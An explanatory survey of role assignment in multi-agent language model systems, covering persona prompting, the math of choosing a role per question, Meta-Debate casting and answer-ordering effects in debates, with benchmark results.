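# Dynamic role assignment, query-conditioned role prompts and self-play role evolution in multi-agent language model systems

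## Roles in multi-agent language model systems and what can be adapted

A multi-agent language model system is a program that runs a team of several agents on one problem and passes text between them. An agent is a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Some agents can also use tools, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. The language model underlying an agent is its backbone. An agent's role is its function in the team, such as solver, critic or judge, and its role prompt is the set of system instructions that describe that function.

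In the first widely used systems, from 2023, designers usually wrote the roles by hand and used the same roles for every problem. Researchers have since built systems that choose, write or revise roles for each question, change which agents read which messages, or train one model in several roles. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models, so a gain measured on GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 may not carry over to the models of late 2026.

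### One question, three roles

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a geometry question to show how a team can correct an error. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it is back where it started. The question is how many times A revolves.

The solver divides B's circumference, 6πr, by A's, 2πr, and answers 3. The critic receives the question, the solver's answer and a role prompt telling it to disagree. It replies that A also makes one turn by travelling around B, which brings the total to 4. The judge reads both arguments and chooses 4. This is correct because the centre of A moves along a circle of radius 4r, a distance of 8πr, and 8πr divided by 2πr is 4. When the model reviewed its own answer without a critic, it repeated the division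 and again answered 3.

All three agents can run on the same backbone, so the critic need not be better at mathematics than the solver. The two receive different instructions and input text. But one example cannot show whether the critic's role prompt produced the answer 4, since the solver might also have reached it on a second attempt.

### What determines an agent's answer

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) describes an agent by its base model, system prompt and tools. At each step, the agent's next message comes from a probability distribution b(· | p, h), where b is the base model, p is the system prompt that assigns the role, and h is the history visible at that step, including tool results. Two agents with the same b, p and h are therefore interchangeable. Under certain conditions, if all the agents in a team share a base model, one model can play each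 of them in turn within a single conversation.

An adaptation has to change one of these three terms. Training is a special case because it keeps the same backbone but changes its weights, the numerical parameters a model learns.

| What changes | Term it alters | In the rolling-circle team |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Backbone | A different language model plays the critic |
| Prompt | Role prompt | The critic's instructions now include tracing the path of A's centre |
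| Topology | Context | The critic works without seeing the solver's answer, and the judge compares the two |
| Weights | Backbone, through training | The same model, after training on many such exchanges, answers differently under the same prompt |

Topology means the graph of which agents receive messages from which. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), which selects prompts and models for each role together, compares several topologies. Three agents may work independently, and a mechanical step then combines their answers. They may also all report to a summariser, form a chain in which each stage builds on the one before, or exchange messages as peers over two rounds. In the study's "dynamic" arrangement, the system selects roles from a pool of five according to the context.

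The rows of the table are less separate in practice. A new prompt for the critic changes the critic's message and therefore the judge's context. Adding an agent changes the graph and adds another role prompt. *TacoMAS* (2026) divides the system slightly differently, into topology (the agents and the links between them) and capability (each agent's prompt, memory and tools), and revises both while working on a query. If an experiment changes two things at once, researchers cannot attribute the gain to either one unless they also test each alone.

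In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that organise work at run time without changing the parameters from methods that put new behaviour into the weights. They also distinguish adaptation within a single task from adaptation that carries over to later tasks. Changes to the weights carry over, and so does a rewritten role prompt if the system stores it.

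### Teams, workflows and ways of counting

A team is homogeneous if all its agents share one backbone and heterogeneous if it mixes backbones. The rolling-circle team is homogeneous when GPT-3.5-Turbo plays every part and heterogeneous when Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model, replaces it as judge. Role assignment, the choice of which model fills each role, is a problem only for heterogeneous teams. Designers usually make this choice once, but *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure called Meta-Debate to make it separately for each question.

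A workflow is the complete plan of a team: its agents, their prompts and the order in which messages pass between them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, distinguish two ways of producing one. Task-level design searches for the workflow with the highest average score on a validation set, then reuses it for every question of that kind. For example, a designer might try several teams on a sample of geometry problems, find that solver, critic and judge do best, and use that team for all the other geometry problems. Query-level design trains or prompts a generator to produce a new workflow for each question, so the rolling circle problem might get a critic with a geometry prompt while a simple sum gets only a solver. Task-level design uses tokens (the word fragments that models process) to search for a workflow once, whereas query-level design uses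 them to produce a workflow for every question. AFlow, a task-level search method, used between roughly a million and a hundred million tokens to design workflows on four benchmarks.

Any multi-agent team should be compared with the much simpler option of asking one model several times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled several lines of reasoning from one model, without assigning roles, and took the most common final answer. They called this method self-consistency. In their example, two of three samples for a word problem about selling eggs reach $18 and the third is wrong, so the method returns $18. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

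Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If three attempts at the rolling circle problem give 3, 4 and 3, self-consistency returns 3, although the correct answer is 4. The question still counts towards coverage, the share of questions that at least one attempt answers correctly. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that the coverage of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues to fix, rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. A system can turn coverage into accuracy only if it can recognise the correct attempt. In programming, tests can often do this. Elsewhere the system has to rely on another signal, such as agreement between agents or a judge's score, which may be wrong.

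### Two debate formats

In multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Two formats recur in the research on role assignment, and a role means something different in each.

MAD, the debate format of Liang and colleagues, assigns agents opposing sides. An opening prompt sets the topic and states that the debaters need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer. The affirmative side states its view. The negative side is told "You disagree with the affirmative side's points" and must give reasons and its own answer. Both speak in a fixed order and read the debate so far. After each round, a judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged, and if so, the debate stops. If the judge has found no correct solution by the round limit, which is three in the main experiments,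 it extracts a final answer from the whole debate.

On 200 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo (the March 2023 version) scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with multi-agent debate (MAD). GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%, so on this test switching to the stronger model improved accuracy more than adding debate did. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the GPT-4 debater won 136 to 52 arguing the negative and 120 to 77 arguing the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the judge favouring its own backbone model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger debater, so its wins could reflect better answers, favouritism or both.

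*Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes Diverse Multi-Agent Debate (DMAD), which gives each agent a different reasoning method instead of an opposing side. All the agents run on the same model. In the paper's example, they must find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13. One agent works step by step (chain-of-thought prompting), another starts from the relevant principle, Pythagoras' theorem (step-back prompting), and a third writes a Python program (program-of-thoughts prompting). Each then reads the others' working and updates its own answer. The main text-only experiments used three agents and two rounds, followed by a majority vote.

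On 700 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 67.29% |
| Chain of thought, self-consistency over three samples | 68.57% |
| MAD, with opposing sides and a judge | 62.43% |
| Debate, all three agents using chain of thought | 70.57% |
| DMAD | 71.14% |

DMAD scored highest, but it answered only four more questions out of 700 correctly than three agents that shared one reasoning method. On LLaMA-3-70B, a debate in which all agents wrote programs scored slightly higher than DMAD (46.43% against 45.71%). MAD's poor result is more striking. Its format had helped GPT-3.5-Turbo on trick questions, but on ordinary competition mathematics GPT-4o-mini did worse with it than with a single attempt. This is reason enough not to assume that any set of roles works well in general.

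### From fixed casts to roles chosen at run time

Early systems borrowed their roles from human occupations. In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had a person supply an idea and pick two roles, such as a stock trader who gives instructions and a Python programmer who carries them out. A system message fixed each role before the conversation began, and included the command "Never flip roles!" because agents had swapped roles in preliminary trials. For the large datasets, a language model generated the roles, but each pair still kept its roles throughout the conversation.

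*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models a software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a system design, a project manager distributes the tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. Each role has its own goal, constraints and tools, and the agents hand over structured documents instead of chatting. With GPT-4, the system solved 85.9% of the programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark on the first attempt. Besides the division into roles, the engineer's ability to run its code and repair errors also improved performance, adding 5.4 percentage points on MBPP, a similar benchmark.

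*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) moves part of role assignment to run time. A recruiter agent reads the goal and writes descriptions of the experts needed. Those experts discuss the problem and act, then an evaluator compares the outcome with the goal and sends feedback to the recruiter, which can change the group for the next round. On HumanEval, GPT-4 (June 2023) scored 83.5% with plain chain of thought, 87.2% with a single recruited expert and 89.0% with a group. The single-expert version also included recruitment and evaluation, and it achieved most of the gain without a group. On mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse in a group than alone, partly because agents abandoned correct answers after receiving mistaken feedback.

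Later systems took selection and generation further. Some choose agents or links from an existing set for each question, while others, such as MetaGen, write new roles as the system runs. The 2026 survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* still describes the older approach, static role allocation, as simple and effective for structured work, with software development as its standard example.

The case against fixed roles has three parts, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGen*, set out together:

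- **Mismatch with the task.** Problems differ in the tools they need and the errors they invite, so a cast that suits one may hinder another. In the MetaGen experiments with DeepSeek-V3, a fixed tree of agents beat zero-shot chain of thought on HumanEval, 93.9% to 89.0%, but lost badly on GSM8K, 77.5% to 93.1%.
- **A structure that cannot react.** If the team's design is final before work begins, evidence that turns up halfway cannot change who takes part or who reads what. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes a concrete case in the original MetaGPT code: files accumulated where the architect's initial design had placed them, and not where the task expected them, because each later role worked from the previous role's output.
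- **Hand-written prompts.** Someone has to write the instructions for every role and revise them for each new kind of task. Chen and colleagues had already objected in 2023 that this requires prior knowledge of the task, which is hard to supply when the problems vary widely.

The MetaGen figures support the first complaint for one fixed arrangement, but they do not show that a system can pick a better one in advance. Flexible roles can also cause new failures. *Roles with Rails* (2026) warns that unconstrained edits that persist beyond a single decision can remove a useful role, duplicate an existing one or break the output format that another agent needs to check the work.

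## What a role prompt changes and whether the best role can be predicted

Choosing a role for each question can help only if different role prompts lead a model to get different questions right and the system can predict which role suits each question. Researchers have mostly tested this on single models, where the effect of the role prompt is easier to see because there is no debate or vote. They call the method persona prompting, and it puts an identity, such as "You are a lawyer", before the question.

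### 162 personas on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, whose revised version covers models released up to 2024. They tested 162 personas (112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend) on nine open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional knowledge.

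On average, no persona did significantly better than the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and a few, such as "ecologist" on Mistral, did worse. Personas from the question's field scored only 0.004 higher than personas from other fields, which is about ten questions in 2,410.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for the best persona question by question. If they chose it in hindsight, knowing the correct answers, accuracy rose significantly. So for many questions that a model got wrong, some persona led to the right answer. They tried to find that persona automatically in several ways:

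- taking the persona whose wording was most similar to the question
- training a classifier to recognise the question's field, then using the persona with the best record in that field
- training a classifier to predict which personas would succeed

None came close to the hindsight score. Most did only slightly better than picking a persona at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. The field classifier was right on 78.1% of test questions, so the main difficulty was that knowing a question's field helps little in predicting which persona will work.

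The hindsight score also overstates what a selector could gain. It counts a question as solved if any of 162 attempts is correct, so it rises with repeated attempts even if the roles have no effect. Suppose a model is right only half the time on 40% of questions. Two runs of the same prompt will then differ in correctness on about 20% of all questions, and picking the better run for each question in hindsight adds 10 points to accuracy. No selector could gain those points, because nothing in the question determines which run will succeed. Even when a model's output is deterministic, small changes in wording can have a similar effect.

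In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) controlled for this kind of noise by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Behaviour varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases on every model and all five datasets. This is good evidence that personas do more than reword the prompt, but it doesn't show whether anyone can predict which persona will be right.

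### How good a selector has to be

A selector has to beat the best single role, which is harder than beating a random choice. Suppose roles A and B are both right on the same 50% of questions, only A is right on another 20%, only B is right on another 15%, and neither is right on the remaining 15%. Always using A gives 70% accuracy, while choosing perfectly between A and B for each question gives 85%.

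The choice matters only on the 35% of questions where exactly one role is right. If the selector picks the right role with probability p on those questions, its accuracy in per cent is

50 + 35p

The selector's accuracy exceeds the 70% from always using A only if p is greater than 20/35, or about 0.57. Choosing between the roles by coin toss gives 67.5%, which is worse than always using A. A selector with p = 0.65 reaches 72.75%, which is less than a fifth of the possible improvement over always using A.

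In general, let c be the share of questions that both roles get right, a the share that only A gets right and b the share that only B gets right, where A is the better role. Always using A scores c + a, and the selector scores c + p(a + b). The selector therefore wins if

p > a / (a + b)

The threshold is 0.5 when the roles are equally accurate and rises as the gap in their accuracy widens. If only B were right on just 5% of questions in the example, p would have to exceed 0.8, and even a perfect selector would gain only 5 points. With more than two roles, let C be the share of questions that every role gets right, M the accuracy of the best single role and H the hindsight score. To beat the best single role, the selector must pick a correct role on more than (M − C)/(H − C) of the questions that some roles get right and others get wrong. The candidates should include "no role", since it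 is often the best option.

A selector may do better by switching rarely. If it keeps A on 95% of the questions that only A gets right, and switches to B on just 30% of those that only B gets right, it loses 1 point and gains 4.5, for a total of 73.5%. The formula leaves out the computation the selector uses, which may be another model call for every question.

### What later studies found

Zheng and colleagues used one-line identities from a fixed list. Later studies tried longer descriptions and expert identities generated for each question, with more mixed results.

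*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models from 2024 on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. In one part of the experiment, Gemma-2-27B read each question and named a suitable expert at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation. Across all the models and types of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of tasks with the middle level of detail and getting worse on none. But Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks with the narrowest experts, twice as many as it improved on, so matching the expert more closely to the question did not guarantee a better answer.

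Persona details irrelevant to the task sometimes reduced accuracy more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave models a name, such as Gustavo, or a favourite colour, and in the most extreme case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. That figure comes from the worst persona in a group, so it overstates the typical effect, but it is a reason to be cautious about systems that write elaborate characters for their agents.

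The kind of task seems to matter more than the choice of expert. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) studied mostly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a short expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. This effect of length may explain why Zheng and colleagues found Qwen2.5-7B insensitive to their one-line personas. But a "safety monitor" persona improved safety, raising the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

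Hu and colleagues also compared a random persona, an expert matched to the type of task and their own system, PRISM, which learns when to use persona behaviour at all. The overall score combines open-ended conversation, MMLU and safety:

| Model | No persona | Random persona | Matched expert | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 81.5 |
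| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 70.3 |

The matched expert beat having no persona on one of three models, and by only 0.4 points. Part of the loss on Llama may come from the answer format. With the matched expert, Llama scored 21.8% on MMLU's four-option social science questions, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing.

During PRISM's training, the model answers practice queries with and without an expert persona, then judges which answer is better. It compares each pair twice, swapping the order, and the persona answer has to win both times. From these results, a small gate learns which queries to send to an adapter, a set of extra weights that reproduces the winning behaviour without the persona prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gate sent about 6% of MMLU questions to the adapter but 73–78% of safety prompts. Fine-tuning an adapter without the gate gave overall scores of 70.0,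 80.5 and 67.3, so most of PRISM's advantage seems to come from using the adapter selectively. The gate's task is much easier than picking one persona out of 162, since it mainly has to distinguish factual questions from requests where style or safety matters.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, more directly tested selecting a role for each question. They wrote 38 expert role prompts and had GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, answer 1,140 open-ended questions. In the best selection method, a similarity search shortlisted roles and Gemini Flash picked one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

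| Condition | Expertise depth | Clarity | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by similarity alone | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.349 |
| Role chosen by similarity and Gemini Flash | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.382 |

Choosing roles with Gemini Flash worked significantly better than choosing by similarity alone, so a selector can help. But it only reversed the drop in scores that the roles had caused, leaving the average no better than with no role at all. The roles made answers deeper but less clear. They raised scores slightly when the user wanted advice (4.403 against 4.376) and lowered them when the user wanted an explanation (4.319 against 4.435). Based on these figures, a system that sorted the two kinds of question perfectly and used a role only for advice would average about 4.41, a gain of 0.02 on a five-point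 scale.

Model size may also matter. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), the effect of personas on reasoning benchmarks peaked at 7 billion parameters and shrank almost to noise at 14 billion, while instruction-following stayed sensitive to personas at every size. This pattern is not universal, since Zheng and colleagues found that more personas were harmful on Llama-3-70B than on the smaller Llama 3 model.

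### Naming an identity and giving a procedure

Many role prompts combine a title, such as "You are an expert in geometry", with instructions for solving the problem. An instruction such as "Trace the path of the circle's centre before counting the turns" adds geometry that the title lacks, and it would help with the rolling circle problem whether or not the prompt also named an expert. A gain from a "geometry expert" prompt may therefore come from the instructions rather than the title.

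In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) tested three small reasoning models in six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher, on 1,568 exam questions from elementary school to A-level. Naming the role hardly changed accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 91.5% across the six roles and 91.6% with no role, and Gemma-4-E4B and OLMo-3-7B-Think each scored 0.6 percentage points lower with a role.

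Explicit rules had a much larger effect on two of the models. When the prompt told Qwen3.5-4B to answer "idk" to anything beyond its role's level, its accuracy on those harder questions fell from 89.8% to 43.4%, but it still scored 92.0% on questions within the role's level. Gemma-4-E4B also withheld answers to the harder questions, though it lost more accuracy on the easier ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think answered almost as before. The experiment shows that rules can make a model withhold answers it is able to give, but not that they can help it answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

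*Talk Less, Call Right* (Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, 2025), an earlier contest entry, provides some evidence of improvement. It used GPT-4o mini to play video game characters that had to talk to a player and call functions, for instance to look up an item. The baseline scored 0.519, and adding a fuller description of the role, the character and the scene raised this to 0.523. A prompt with procedural rules scored 0.571. The rules required the model to call a function before speaking, make at most one call per turn and copy parameter names exactly. They addressed mistakes seen in earlier runs, such as characters chatting when they should have looked something up. Most of the improvement was in the task-oriented part of the contest, where the score rose from 0.442 to 0.531.

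Roles can also supply criteria for judging. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses five roles, a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist, to each write a checklist for the answer to a question. A model then scores answers against the combined list. Each role's template specifies what to look for, such as evidence, communication and safety for the educator. With GPT-OSS-120B, the method reached 74.5% on RewardBench-2, a test of whether a judge picks the better answer, against 64.4% for the strongest method with a single generic evaluator. Using five roles also means making five calls and can produce more criteria, so the role identities alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

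Fu and colleagues considered choosing different roles for each question but decided against it. They call finding the most relevant roles an "ill-posed" problem and expect that a model choosing the roles would introduce the biases they want to remove. They use the same five roles every time, and only the domain expert adapts to the subject. This takes more calls, but no selector can leave out a role that was needed.

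### Five role prompts on one backbone

In *Symphony-Coord*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried role prompts inside a multi-agent system. Appendix G gives five prompts for a single model, DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025), which cast it as a planner, a coder, a mathematician, a retrieval agent and a writer. Each prompt names a function, lists two or three capabilities and adds a few lines on how to behave, such as telling the mathematician to check its computations. All five roles answer in the same one-line format, in a single call without tools. The retrieval agent therefore has nothing to search, and its prompt can only make it more careful about facts. The randomness of the output and the maximum length also differ slightly between roles.

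The appendix doesn't give the accuracy of each role, so readers can't use it to calculate how often only one role was right or how much accuracy a perfect choice of role would add. Guan and colleagues do report how a learned router divided the work on GSM8K, where an even split would have given each role 20%.

| Role prompt | Share of selected plans | Share of subtasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
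| Planner | 59% | 7% |
| Mathematician | 38% | 41% |
| Coder | 3% | 16% |
| Writer | 0% | 22% |
| Retrieval agent | 0% | 14% |

Guan and colleagues describe this as an emergent division of labour. The planner mostly plans, and the mathematician does the largest share of the calculating. But the router selects roles partly by how closely their stated capabilities match the wording of the task, so a planner could receive planning work because of its label. The router also learns partly from whether an answer agreed with the final vote, which can be wrong. The writer carried out more than a fifth of the subtasks on a mathematics benchmark, which suggests that the role made little difference for many of them.

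On one more encouraging diagnostic, the router scored a perfect 1.00 on GSM8K for selecting the agent with the best record on each type of task. This is still a choice by category, such as always using role A for one kind of problem. To do better, a selector would have to recognise individual questions where the usual best role fails and another succeeds.

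## Choosing which model takes which role in a debate

Designers of debate teams that mix different models usually assign the roles once, either by trying a few assignments on sample questions or by following a rule of thumb, such as using stronger models as debaters and a weaker one as judge. A model's score when working alone doesn't reliably predict how well it will do in a debate. On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Pixtral Large (both 2024) scored almost the same alone, at 44.42% and 43.08%. In MAD, a debate format with two opposing sides and a judge, an all-Claude team scored 54.24% and an all-Pixtral team scored 44.64%.

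These figures come from the January 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced Meta-Debate, the procedure that assigns models to roles separately for each question.

### How Meta-Debate fills the roles

The procedure starts with a question, a set of roles and a set of models.

1. Every model drafts a proposal for every role. A proposal is what the model would contribute in that role. A candidate for the affirmative side answers the question and explains its reasoning, while a candidate for the negative side responds to the affirmative's answer.
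2. Every model scores all the proposals for each role, including its own, from 1 to 5 on criteria written for that role.
3. The system averages the reviewers' scores for each proposal.
4. The model with the highest average takes the role. One model can win several roles.

Let s(k, i, j) be the score that reviewer k gives to model j's proposal for role i. With m models, the average score is

S(i, j) = [s(1, i, j) + s(2, i, j) + … + s(m, i, j)] / m

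and role i goes to the model j for which S(i, j) is largest:

π(i) = argmaxⱼ S(i, j)

Suppose three reviewers score two candidates for the negative side, giving the first 2, 3 and 2 and the second 5, 4 and 5. The averages are 2.33 and 4.67, so the second candidate gets the role. The scores depend on the question, so the next question may lead to a different assignment of roles.

In advance, a language model drafts two or three criteria for judging candidates, based on a description of the role and a few sample questions. The system therefore needs no questions with known answers. For the affirmative side on science questions, the criteria are accuracy, including reaching the right answer, and technical depth.

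One of the paper's examples shows how the scores can reflect the role. The affirmative side had given a wrong answer to a competition mathematics question that included a diagram. One candidate for the negative side agreed with the answer, and a reviewer gave that candidate a score of 2 for offering no critique. Another candidate pointed out the error and received a 5.

With three models and three roles, the first step takes nine calls. Each model can review all three proposals for a role in one call, so the second step takes another nine. That makes 18 calls before the debate starts, whereas a whole DMAD debate, with three agents and two rounds, takes six. In general, m models and n roles require 2mn calls, and each review prompt gets longer as the number of models grows. *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead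 describes a method that starts with random role assignments and learns the roles during training.

### Results on GPQA

Zhang and colleagues tested Meta-Debate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pixtral Large and Nova Premier, a 2025 Amazon model. They compared it with teams that used one model for every role and with three random assignments of models to roles, each fixed for the whole benchmark.

| Cast | MAD | DMAD |
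|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in every role | 44.64% | 50.45% |
| Nova in every role | 52.46% | 54.46% |
| Claude in every role | 54.24% | 58.93% |
| Three random casts | 50.67%, 52.23%, 55.58% | 53.57%, 58.26%, 60.27% |
| Meta-Debate | 59.15% | 66.29% |

Meta-Debate answered 22 more questions correctly than the all-Claude team in MAD and 33 more in DMAD. It beat the best random role assignment by 16 questions in MAD and 27 in DMAD.

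The abstract reports gains of up to 74.8% over single-model teams and up to 29.7% over random casts. In these results, the largest relative gain is about 32% over a single-model team (Pixtral in MAD, 59.15 / 44.64 = 1.325) and about 24% over a random cast. The paper also tests single-model teams on two benchmarks with images, MathVision and RealWorldQA, but gives no Meta-Debate scores for them. The abstract's percentages could come from those benchmarks, but the paper doesn't explain them.

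The comparison also leaves out the best fixed assignment of models to roles. There are 27 ways to assign three models to three roles, and the experiment covered at most six of them in each format. If the 24 mixed assignments vary about as much as the three random ones did, the best of them would score around 58% in MAD and 64% in DMAD. This is a rough estimate from three assignments, but it suggests that much of Meta-Debate's lead might disappear if it were compared with the best assignment found by trying all 27 on a validation set. That search would take more computation at the start but no extra computation per question.

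### Better casting or better answers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to matching models with roles that suit them. But a proposal for the affirmative side already contains an answer, and reviewers score it partly on whether that answer is right. Choosing the best proposal could therefore improve accuracy even if every model were equally good at every role.

The experimental settings make this more likely. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes their output nearly deterministic, and the prompt for an affirmative proposal is essentially the prompt that opens a MAD debate, so the winning model will probably open with the answer the reviewers just preferred. In another of the paper's examples, one candidate misjudged the direction around two buoys and scored 3, while the other reasoned correctly and scored 5. The second became the affirmative side, and the debate ended with the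 right answer. The system might have reached the same answer by simply returning that candidate's proposal.

In DMAD, the roles are three methods of solving the problem, so every proposal is a full solution. Meta-Debate picks the most convincing of three solutions for each method, so the debate can start from three answers that have already passed a review. Meta-Debate beat the best single-model team by 7.4 points in DMAD and 4.9 in MAD. Answer selection would produce a larger lead in DMAD, but one benchmark can't establish the cause.

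The paper doesn't report two controls that would help to separate the explanations. The first would use the same 18 calls without a debate, either to produce nine solutions and nine reviews and return the highest-scoring solution, or to produce 18 independent solutions and take a majority vote. If this matched Meta-Debate, neither the role assignment nor the debate would be adding anything. The second would keep the debate but use a fixed role assignment, with the winning proposals as the opening statements. Any remaining advantage for Meta-Debate would be better evidence that some models suit particular roles.

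The reviewers' scores may also be biased. Models score their own proposals and could favour them, although *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) found that agents in debates defer to others far more often than they favour themselves.

### The order in which agents read the answers

Choosing the models for a debate doesn't determine whose argument the other agents read last. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) isolated this factor in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Their debates have no judge or role prompts. Several copies of one model answer the question, then each copy reads the others' answers and updates its own. The researchers changed only the agents' positions, which determine the order in which the prompt lists their answers.

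The Truth Last order puts the correct answers at the end of the list. In 20 runs on two reasoning tasks, with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B (2024), it was significantly more accurate than a fixed order, a random order or one that put the correct answers first.

A more extreme test used three logic puzzles about the order of seven objects. For each puzzle, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions, showed all 80 to Qwen2.5-7B and asked for an answer 50 times.

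| Puzzle | Accuracy with correct solutions last | Accuracy with incorrect solutions last |
|---|---|---|
| Ages of seven vehicles | 94% | 0% |
| Prices of seven fruits | 100% | 4% |
| Positions of seven books | 78% | 2% |

The solutions were the same in both columns, so an agent that judged them on their merits would have scored about the same in both. Even with all 40 correct solutions at the start, adding about ten incorrect ones at the end cut accuracy to around half or lower. The researchers repeated the test with Qwen2.5-3B and reached the same conclusions. Three puzzles and two small models are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the effect is too large to ignore when designing a debate.

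A real system can't use Truth Last because it doesn't know which answers are correct. The researchers therefore propose Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC), which uses agreement as a substitute. If Vᵢ is agent i's current answer, its consistency score is

c(i) = Σ Pr(Vᵢ = Vₖ), summed over all other agents k

When each agent has given one answer, every term is either 1 or 0, so c(i) is the number of other agents that agree with agent i. MADC lists the agents in ascending order of this score, so those with the most common answer come last.

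Suppose ten agents try the rolling circle problem. Six answer 3 and four answer 4. Each agent that answered 3 scores 5, and each that answered 4 scores 3. MADC therefore puts the wrong answer, 3, last, while Truth Last would put the correct answer, 4, last. MADC gives the majority extra influence even when the majority is wrong.

The table gives accuracy on the Logical Deduction task with ten agents and one round of debate.

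| Model | Self-consistency | Debate, usual order | Debate with MADC | Debate with Truth Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025) | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |

MADC improved on the usual order for all four models. On the last two, however, it mainly reversed losses caused by the debate, and self-consistency was still better. Across nine models and three tasks, self-consistency beat MADC in five cases. The Truth Last column is not a realistic target because the order reveals information about the answer.

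MADC also depends on having many agents. With three, as in most role-based debates, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.8 across four combinations of model and task. A designer with few agents could instead randomise the order for each reader, so that no agent always comes last. This would not make the agents better at judging the arguments, however.

### Strength and diversity of the team

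Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found no significant effect from the order in which agents discussed the characters in a puzzle. Each character was a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either, and the agents debated one character at a time. This finding doesn't contradict the results above, because the study didn't test whether the last answer in a prompt has too much influence. The estimated effect of discussion order was 3.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so a modest benefit remains possible.

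The study is more informative about which models to put in a team. Each agent first solved the whole puzzle independently. The agents then discussed each character, could revise their answers, and finally voted on each character's identity. Teams usually had three agents, drawn from small 2025 models such as GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Flash. Debate raised the average agent's accuracy from 35% to 77% on four-character puzzles and from 23% to 45% on eight-character ones.

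A team's accuracy before the debate was the strongest predictor of its final result. In a regression on 745 observations, teams whose initial accuracy in identifying the characters was 10 percentage points higher finished about 6 points higher. Teams that began without a clear majority finished 8.5 points higher than otherwise similar teams, which suggests that some initial disagreement is useful.

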